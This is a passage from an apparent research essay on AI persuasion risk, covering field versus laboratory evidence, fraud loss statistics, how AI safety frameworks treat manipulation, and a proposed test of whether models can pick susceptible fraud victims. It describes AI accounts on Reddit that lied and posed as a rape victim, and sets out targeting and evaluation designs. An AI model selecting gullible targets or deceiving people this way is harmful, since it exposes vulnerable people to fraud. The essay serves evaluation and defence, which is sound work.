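A persuader could get around this problem by altering a chatbot that people already use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes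 by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question, those effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

This is the best evidence that laboratory effects shrink in ordinary use. But the average includes people who rarely or never brought the policy up, so it doesn't show that covert arguments fail when people encounter them. If someone altered an assistant with 100 million users, an effect of one percentage point would amount to a million people, although an effect that small is near the limit of what an experiment of this size can distinguish from zero.

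### Critics who accept the laboratory results

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, doesn't dispute the experiments. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), he admits that five years ago he would have doubted that chatbots could raise more money than experienced campaigners. But he thinks getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects the same obstacles to limit good uses of persuasive AI, such as helping people quit smoking.

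Linch (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also accepts that AI beats professionals at narrow tasks. But Linch defines persuasion to include building relationships, capturing attention and deceiving people. By that definition, Linch places current AI between a typical person and a typical professional, mainly because AI persuasion seems much rarer and less effective in the real world than professional-level skill would suggest. Linch also discounts the fundraising trial by Hackenburg and colleagues because the donations were small.

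People's impressions of what is happening in the world are better evidence about public campaigns than about fraud. Most people would notice if chatbots were swinging elections. They would be much less likely to notice a successful romance scam, because the victim believes the chatbot is human and may be too embarrassed to tell anyone.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli accepts that AI now out-argues the best humans in experiments. He calls this "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, may not hold their views strongly, and trust the AI by default, and because the AI can write them long paragraphs.

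Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, lost heavily, and fell about four points short of the polls in key races. Tadepalli argues that effective AI messaging should have produced a late swing in their favour. The result is weak evidence about chatbots, because watching an AI-generated advertisement is different from talking to a chatbot, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, in which none of the five operations drew much engagement from real audiences, but that report dates from 2024, when models were much less persuasive.

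Tadepalli's figures from a campaign that used chatbots to text voters are more useful. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting a million voters would bring replies from about 17,000, of whom 1,700 to 3,400 would stay engaged for at least an hour, perhaps with long gaps between messages. That is a poor result for a campaign that needs to sway an electorate, but it might be a very good one for a fraudster. He limits his argument to politics and social media, so it doesn't cover fraud.

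### From contacts to victims

The total loss from a scam is:

people reached × share who engage × share of those who comply × average loss per victim

A scam that reaches one million people, engages 0.1% of them and gets 5% of those to comply will have 50 victims. If they lose an average of $2,000, the total loss is $100,000. Applying the 5% from a laboratory test to everyone reached would predict 50,000 victims, a thousand times too many. The critics are right that this overstates the risk, and the error would remain even if the model were more persuasive.

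But the formula uses the compliance rate among people who choose to engage, while a laboratory measures it among people paid to engage. The two rates can be very different. Suppose 100,000 of the million people are susceptible and half of those comply once in a conversation, and the other 900,000 never comply. A test on randomly chosen people would give a compliance rate of 5%. The table shows what could happen outside the laboratory if 1,000 people engage.

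| How often susceptible people engage | Susceptible people among the 1,000 | Compliance rate | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a fifth as often as others | 20 | 1% | 10 |
| As often as others | 100 | 5% | 50 |
| Six times as often as others | 400 | 20% | 200 |

In the last row, 99.9% of the population still does not engage, but the 1,000 people who do are four times as likely to comply as laboratory participants. Applying the laboratory's 5% rate to them would miss three-quarters of the victims. In the first row, the same rate would give five times the actual number.

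Which row is closest to reality depends on why people reply. People who answer Herley's far-fetched letter have shown that they are gullible, but people who answer a political text may only want to argue with it or waste the sender's time. A campaign's supporters may also be the most likely to answer its messages. If so, the petition results suggest that a laboratory test on a mixed group would overstate how much the campaign changes opinions and understate how many signatures it collects.

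Linch describes a covert experiment that shows how AI could be more persuasive outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o run anonymous accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts changed minds more often than about 98% of human users. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters had put GPT-4o's arguments for the same kind of forum at about the 78th percentile. The two tests measured different things, so the gap doesn't show how much the setting mattered. But the accounts could lie in ways that most ethics committees would forbid, and they took on false identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. They were also talking to people who had asked for an argument, which few voters or fraud victims have done.

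### The price of a vote and the price of a victim

Low engagement is a much bigger obstacle in politics than in fraud. Suppose a campaign and a fraudster can each buy a conversation for $3.68, the price in the first set of Meta advertisements, and each succeeds one time in 20, so that a success costs about $74. The campaign gets one more supporter for that money, when it may need thousands, while the fraudster gets $2,000. The fraudster would break even with one success in about 540 conversations. Real fraudsters have other costs, such as collecting the money, and Meta might take down their advertisements, but the margin is large enough to allow for both.

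Fraud losses are also very unequal, so a typical loss is a poor guide to the total. According to Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion*, more than 11,200 Americans reported losing a total of $398 million to romance scams in the third quarter of 2025. The median loss was $2,218, but the average was about $35,500, or 16 times as much. Fifty victims would lose about $111,000 in total if each lost the median amount, but nearly $1.8 million if their losses matched the average. People may be more likely to report large losses, so the average for all victims is probably lower. Even so, a scam with few victims can do great harm if it takes one person's pension.

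### What the official figures show

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The table gives the categories closest to the scams discussed here, with averages calculated from the totals.

| Category, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
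| Advance-fee fraud | 7,762 | $156 million | $20,100 |
| Lottery, sweepstakes and inheritance fraud | 5,623 | $194 million | $34,500 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |
| Complaints labelled "AI related" | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |

Some scams fit more than one category. A letter about a lost inheritance could belong in the second row or the third. A romance-baiting scam ends in a fake investment, so its losses may appear under investment fraud. The FBI attributes $7.2 billion of losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud, some of which began on dating apps, so the romance figure may leave out much of the money that people lost to someone who had courted them.

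The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, gives a higher figure for romance scams. Americans reported losing $1.48 billion to them in 2025, 22% more than the year before. (The agency wrote "million" in its notice, evidently by mistake, since losses had passed $1.16 billion by the end of September.) Reported losses to all types of fraud rose about 25%, to about $16 billion. The FTC collects reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, so adding its figures to the FBI's could count some losses twice.

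Many victims never report a fraud. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an FTC official says that reported losses are just a fraction of actual ones. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) adjusts the FBI's figures for underreporting and puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. That is about seven times the reported amount, the same multiple as for online crime as a whole. The estimate therefore seems to use the same reporting rate for AI-enabled fraud as for other online crime, although someone deceived by a convincing AI may be less likely to realise it was fraud.

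Counts based on the AI label could be too low or too high. Victims often can't tell whether a model wrote the messages they received, so the FBI must be missing many cases. But some people may wrongly blame AI, and a complaint about a bogus AI trading program might carry the label even if no model persuaded anyone.

The average loss in AI-related complaints is about twice the average for all complaints, but AI may not be the reason. Scammers may use it mainly in schemes that were already lucrative, such as investment fraud, where the average loss is three times higher still. The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in 2025, according to PPC Land, so there is also no trend to examine.

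Total losses reported to the FBI rose by $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. The $893 million in AI-related losses would account for only about a fifth of that increase, even if AI caused all of them and there were no such losses in 2024. AI-related cases that weren't labelled as such could raise that share, while money that scammers would have stolen anyway would lower it. The official figures show that people reported AI in some costly frauds, but not that AI raised losses. Finding out whether it did would require data on otherwise similar scams with and without AI, which the Chainalysis figures don't provide.

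## How can a persuasion test measure target selection?

To measure how well a model selects targets, a researcher has to let it choose whom to persuade, then compare its choices with people picked at random. The main laws and company policies on AI manipulation do not specifically require this.

### What the rules require

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The ban applies if the aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says that Article 5(1)(a) bans subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that do significant harm. The Forum puts the maximum fine at 35 million euros or 7% of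 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(b) could cover a model that learned to exploit elderly users even if nobody intended it to, because a harmful effect is enough. It might not cover a model that singled out people for liking red, as one did in experiments by Williams and colleagues, because liking red has nothing to do with age, disability or circumstances. Article 5(1)(a) might still apply. Neither provision prescribes a test for the practice it forbids.

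The EU also has a code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI, which Akbulut and colleagues note is voluntary. Its safety chapter is for providers of the most capable models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they must write scenarios showing how each risk could arise in the real world. A provider could write and test a scenario in which a model picks out easy victims. But it could also settle for one about mass political persuasion, for which an average effect is a reasonable measure.

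Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last revised in April, a model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially. The definition does not mention who is persuaded or who chooses them. The framework's lower tier, for capabilities that could do significant but not severe harm, does not yet include manipulation, so the framework might not cover fraud against a few thousand susceptible people.

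OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate risk in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable, not possible in the same way with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

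Fraud would probably not meet that definition of severe harm. All the internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025 cost $20.9 billion, about a tenth of the $200 billion needed to count as hundreds of billions. The framework still covers persuasion in one category that OpenAI is researching, long-range autonomy, which includes the ability to trick people when a cyberattack requires it. That resembles the case in which a model needs only one accomplice.

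OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still lists only three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The list could change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). For now, a developer could probably comply with all these rules without letting a model choose whom to persuade.

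### A proposed test

Researchers have tried several parts of this proposed test separately, but no published test appears to combine them. The first stage checks whether people differ in susceptibility, and the second checks whether the model can find the susceptible ones.

Before recruiting participants, the researcher describes what the attacker wants, how many conversations they can hold and what they know about potential targets. For example, a fraudster might want security codes from a bank's customers, be able to hold 500 conversations, and have 10,000 names with public social media profiles. This fraudster can be selective because 500 conversations would reach only 5% of the names, whereas holding 9,000 would mean approaching nearly everyone. A list of past victims would also give the fraudster far more information for choosing targets. Because a lift measured under one set of assumptions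 may be wrong under another, it would be sensible to test at least two, such as profiles alone and profiles plus each person's reply to an opening message.

The researcher then needs a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. Each participant could receive an invented security code and a small bonus, and be warned that they will lose the bonus if they reveal the code. A persuader posing as a support agent would later ask for the code. Afterwards, everyone would get the full bonus and an explanation. A second task, such as installing a harmless app, would show whether the results apply to more than codes.

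In the first stage, a persuader following a script makes two such requests to about 2,000 people. The first request might make people warier or more trusting, so the second should come at least a few weeks later and look unrelated. If everyone had a 2% chance of complying each time, fewer than one person would comply twice, on average. If susceptibility were as concentrated as in population B of the bank-caller example, about 20 people would. If the first stage found no differences between people, the second stage would probably be pointless for that task.

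In the second stage, the researcher randomly splits a new set of people into two pools. The model receives information about everyone in the first pool and either ranks them or picks as many as it can approach. It must finalize its choices before any conversations begin. The random group comes from the second pool. If the imagined fraudster has a log of past victims, the researcher can also give the model the results of the first stage.

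Testers should also select people from the first pool using a simple rule, such as choosing the oldest first, and have an experienced fraud investigator make a separate selection. Google defines the harm from misuse relative to a world without generative AI, and comparing the model's selection with these two would show how much the model adds. A model that only matched the investigator could still matter, because it could sift through millions of profiles cheaply.

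The same persuader then approaches the people the model chose and the random group, without knowing which group each person is in. Otherwise, it might try harder with the people the model chose. Within each group, the researcher randomly assigns some people to a control conversation on a neutral topic, then gives them the same opportunity to comply. Anyone who ignores the messages counts as refusing, because a real fraudster would get nothing from them either.

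### Did the model find people it can persuade?

Like a campaign that visits only its loyal voters, a model could pick people who would have complied anyway. Suppose the task is to install an app, and some people would install it without any persuasion. These results are invented:

| | Control | Persuaded | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random group | 4% | 6% | 2 points |
| Model's choices, case 1 | 4% | 14% | 10 points |
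| Model's choices, case 2 | 12% | 14% | 2 points |

In both cases, 14% of the people the model chose comply after persuasion, compared with 6% of the random group, so the lift is 2.3. In case 1, persuasion affects the people the model chose five times as much as average. In case 2, the model chose people who like installing apps, and persuasion affects them no more than anyone else. A test without controls would give the same result in both cases.

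Case 2 may be nearly as useful to a fraudster as case 1, because both produce the same number of installations. But a developer deciding whether the model's persuasive ability is dangerous needs to know which case occurred.

This design measures selection before the first message, but romance scammers do much of their selecting during the conversation. To test that, the researcher could give the model a pool of people and a fixed number of messages, and let it drop anyone at any time. In a second, randomly assigned pool, software would make the same model divide its messages equally. The difference in how many people complied would measure how much the model gained from choosing. Participants would have to be free to ignore messages without losing pay, because whether someone replies is one of the most useful signals a scammer gets.

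### How to judge a ranking

Most studies look for differences in susceptibility by estimating subgroup effects. If X stands for a person's measured characteristics, Y(1) for the outcome with persuasion and Y(0) for the outcome without it, the effect on people with characteristics x is:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

A model might choose targets by something the researcher never recorded, such as a turn of phrase in someone's profile. The researcher can still judge how well the model ranks potential targets without knowing how it arrived at the ranking.

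The targeting operator characteristic, or TOC, is a curve that shows how much a ranking helps. For each share q of the population, starting with the highest-ranked people, it gives:

TOC(q) = average effect in the top-ranked share q − average effect in everyone

The imperfect screen in the bank-caller example flagged 4.8% of a town's residents, and 20% of those complied. If a caller who wanted to reach more people picked the rest at random, the curve would include these points:

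| Share of the town approached | Compliance rate | TOC |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 20% | 18 points |
| 10% | 10.2% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 2.9% | 0.9 points |
| 100% | 2% | 0 points |

The curve ends at zero because a caller who approaches everyone gains nothing from ranking them. A ranking no better than random order would give a flat line at zero.

The ROC curve used in Herley's fraud model serves a similar purpose, but drawing it requires knowing which individuals are viable targets. A persuasion experiment can't show which individuals the persuasion changed, but it can estimate average effects in groups, and the TOC requires only those averages.

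Researchers sometimes summarise the curve by the area under it, which is about 2.8 points here. For fraud, the height of the curve at the attacker's budget is more informative, because a scammer who can approach only 5% of the town is unaffected by how well the model ranks everyone else.

Comparing the model's choices with a random group gives only one point on the curve. To estimate the rest, the researcher can also have the model rank the people in the random group, without letting the ranking affect who is approached. The effects at different ranks then trace the curve, though imprecisely at the top ranks, where the random group has few people.

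### Why the ranking needs new people

A researcher can't judge a ranking on the same people used to build it. Suppose a researcher calls 1,000 people who each have a 2% chance of complying, and about 20 do. A ranking that puts those 20 first looks perfect if the researcher judges it on the same calls. Everyone in the top 2% complied, compared with about 2% overall, so the lift is 50. But if the researcher calls those 20 again, each still has a 2% chance of complying, provided the first call didn't change them.

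The same mistake can be harder to spot in a statistical model. If three of the 20 happen to be left-handed teachers, the model may rank left-handed teachers as easy targets. Testing the ranking on people whose data wasn't used to build it exposes the error, because a coincidence in one group is unlikely to recur in another.

If recruits are scarce, the researcher can divide the sample into fifths and hold out each fifth in turn for testing, as Carrillo and colleagues did, as long as all the data about one person stay in the same fifth. The researcher must not try 20 instructions for choosing targets and report only the most successful, since the best of 20 useless instructions can look good by luck. It would be better to pick the best instruction with one set of people and measure its lift with another.

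### How many people are needed?

Simply recruiting a random sample is an inefficient way to study a small susceptible group. If 2% of the population belongs to it, 1,000 random people will include about 20 of them. Even if the researcher could identify all 20 and persuaded every one of them to talk to the model, a compliance rate of 50% would be uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way:

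1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.22

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. If half of the 20 susceptible people were in the control group, the margin of error for the ten the AI tried to persuade would be about 31 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require trying to persuade about 384 susceptible people, and so recruiting about 19,200 people at random.

The proposed test needs fewer conversations because the model does the searching. Suppose 2% of the random group would comply, and 10% of the model's choices. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about 140 people in each group. This is called 80% power. The number depends heavily on how good the model is at choosing:

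| Random group complies | Model's choices comply | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% | 10% | 140 |
| 2% | 20% | 50 |

A test with 140 people per group would detect a doubling of the compliance rate less than one time in five. If such a test finds no effect, that doesn't show the model can't select targets.

The model also needs enough people to choose from. Finding 140 people to approach requires a pool of 7,000 if the model approaches only the top 2%, or 1,400 if it approaches the top 10%. Most of these people would only have to share a profile or answer a short questionnaire, which costs far less than a conversation.

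A test needs more participants for its control groups if people sometimes comply without persuasion. In case 1 of the app example, the researcher wants to show that the effect of persuasion is 8 points larger on the people the model chose than on the random group. With 80% power, that takes about 310 people in each of the experiment's four cells, or 1,240 in total. A model choosing the top 2% would need a pool of 31,000 people. That pool is large, but less than half the size of the study in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 models. The control groups could be much smaller for the security code, because hardly anyone would hand it over unasked.

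The researcher should report the difference in percentage points as well as the lift, because the difference is more stable. With 140 people per group and compliance rates of 2% and 10%, the researcher should expect about 3 people in the random group and 14 of the model's choices to comply. If only one person in the random group happened to comply, the measured lift would be 14. If six did, it would be 2.3. There is also a 6% chance that nobody in the random group would comply, in which case the lift can't be calculated. A larger random group would make both figures more reliable.

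### Consent and deception

Akbulut and colleagues ran their manipulation experiments under an ethics committee chaired by independent academics. At the end, participants watched a video, read a written explanation and took a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood it. The team regards manipulation as harmful in itself. A test of target selection would make this harm worse, since it would deliberately send manipulative messages to the people who seem least able to resist them.

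Participants can't give fully informed consent to a deception, because someone who expects a fake support agent won't be fooled by one. But they can agree beforehand to receive messages over the next month that may be misleading or written by an AI, and to learn the truth at the end. They can also agree to let the model see particular information about them. The sample may still differ from the public. It would be more susceptible if the most suspicious people declined to take part, though participants may also be more alert than usual, which would reduce their susceptibility. These biases could partly offset each other, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

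Vulnerable people are harder to study safely. Some earlier studies excluded anyone who was ill or distressed, which protected those people but may have removed the ones the model would choose. It would be irresponsible to include them without precautions. Researchers could begin with people who have no known vulnerability and include people at higher risk only if the first results gave a strong reason to. The researchers who posed as a government agency showed that such work is possible with people in their eighties, although their participants already belonged to a long-running study and presumably had some trust in the team.

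Other safeguards could include a limit on the number of requests, a trained person who watches the conversations and can stop them, and a follow-up call to check that nobody remains upset. Threats and declarations of love would be hard to justify at any stage, so the test should leave them out, even though it would then understate what an unscrupulous persuader could achieve.

Researchers also need to take care when they explain the study to participants at the end, because it could be humiliating to learn that a computer picked you as an easy victim. They can truthfully tell everyone that some people were selected by chance and others by a model, without volunteering who was in which group. But participants may have a right to their own data, so the team should agree with its ethics committee beforehand on what to tell someone who asks.

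### Should researchers publish what works?

A successful test would produce a method for finding people who are easy to deceive and a list of participants who were easily deceived. That list would be much like the sucker lists that fraudsters trade, so researchers should separate names from results early and delete individual scores after the analysis.

If researchers publish the instructions that helped a model find susceptible people, fraudsters can copy them. But if they publish nothing, other scientists can't check the work, and banks can't use the same signs of susceptibility to decide which customers to warn. One compromise would be to publish the design, sample sizes, lift and TOC curve, and share the instructions and the most predictive characteristics only with vetted researchers.

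How much to withhold should depend on how much a fraudster would learn. Scam syndicates already look for lonely people with money, so confirming that loneliness matters would tell them little. A working program that scores social media profiles would be much more useful to them.

### Can simulated people take their place?

Simulated people can't be humiliated or robbed, and a researcher can create thousands of them cheaply, but they may not behave like real people. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, compared three groups of about 1,200 each: American adults, language models playing those adults based on their traits, and language models playing invented people. All three groups received messages encouraging environmentally friendly behaviour, either as fixed text or from a chatbot, which was personalised for some participants.

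The real people's views barely changed, while those of both artificial groups shifted significantly. The simulations based on real participants came closer to the real result, but they would still have led a developer to think the chatbot was much more persuasive than it was.

Simulating people is even harder when a test measures target selection, because the simulation has to reproduce the differences between people as well as their average response. A simulation could have the right average compliance rate and still treat a population like B as if it were A. The test can also be circular. If a researcher tells one simulated person to be gullible and another to be sceptical, a model that picks the gullible one has shown only that it can recognise a trait the researcher assigned.

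Simulations are still useful for finding software faults and checking whether a model refuses to choose victims. Researchers can also use them to test requests that would be too dangerous to make of real people, as long as nobody treats the simulated compliance rate as a forecast of how real people would respond.

### Nine automated tests, nine rankings

Developers often use automated tests, most of which have one language model try to persuade another. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, October 2026) shows how much the results depend on the test. It compares nine published methods on the same 15 models. One has the model play a con artist who tries to get donations from a target holding $100. Another has it trick its partner into saying a secret word. Others ask it to argue for an opinion, defend a false claim or rewrite a text to make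 it more persuasive.

The team measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Eight of the nine methods gave consistent results across two halves of their own items, but the average correlation between those eight methods was only 0.25. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine methods. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

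Most of the agreement came from the weaker models, which most methods ranked near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was zero. This figure is imprecise because there are so few models, but safety rules are mainly meant to cover these five.

Refusals explain part of the disagreement between methods. The team scored each refused attempt as zero, so a model that was good at manipulation but unwilling to do it could rank low. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of the secret-word game. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but when told to defend a false claim, it corrected the claim 64% of the time. When it did defend the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Excluding direct refusals and empty replies raised the average correlation between methods from 0.25 to 0.34, so most of the disagreement remained.

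The kind of task may matter too. The average correlation between methods was 0.56 among the five that called for honest persuasion and 0.03 among the three that called for manipulation. With only eight methods, this pattern could be due to chance. Trials with people may show a similar pattern, since rankings have been steadier when the tasks were alike. In the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive of four models on both immigration and the minimum wage, and the chatbots never refused to argue their side. But even in that benchmark, telling the models to rely on information made GPT-4.1 less persuasive and some of the others slightly more so.

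Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tasks that match the risk in question and reporting refusals separately from success. Both apply to target selection. A model that refuses to rank people by gullibility may still be good at it, and someone who removed its safeguards could uncover that ability. OpenAI already measures dangerous capabilities in its tracked categories using versions of its models that rarely refuse. A target-selection test could use such a version to measure ability and the released version to measure willingness.

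None of the nine methods lets the model choose its target, but one tests models on two simulated people, one easy to persuade to eat less meat and one hard. Models that did better with one tended to do worse with the other, with a rank correlation of −0.30. With only 15 models, a correlation of that size could be due to chance. But if the pattern is real, the model that is most persuasive with an average person may not be the most dangerous when it can choose easy targets.
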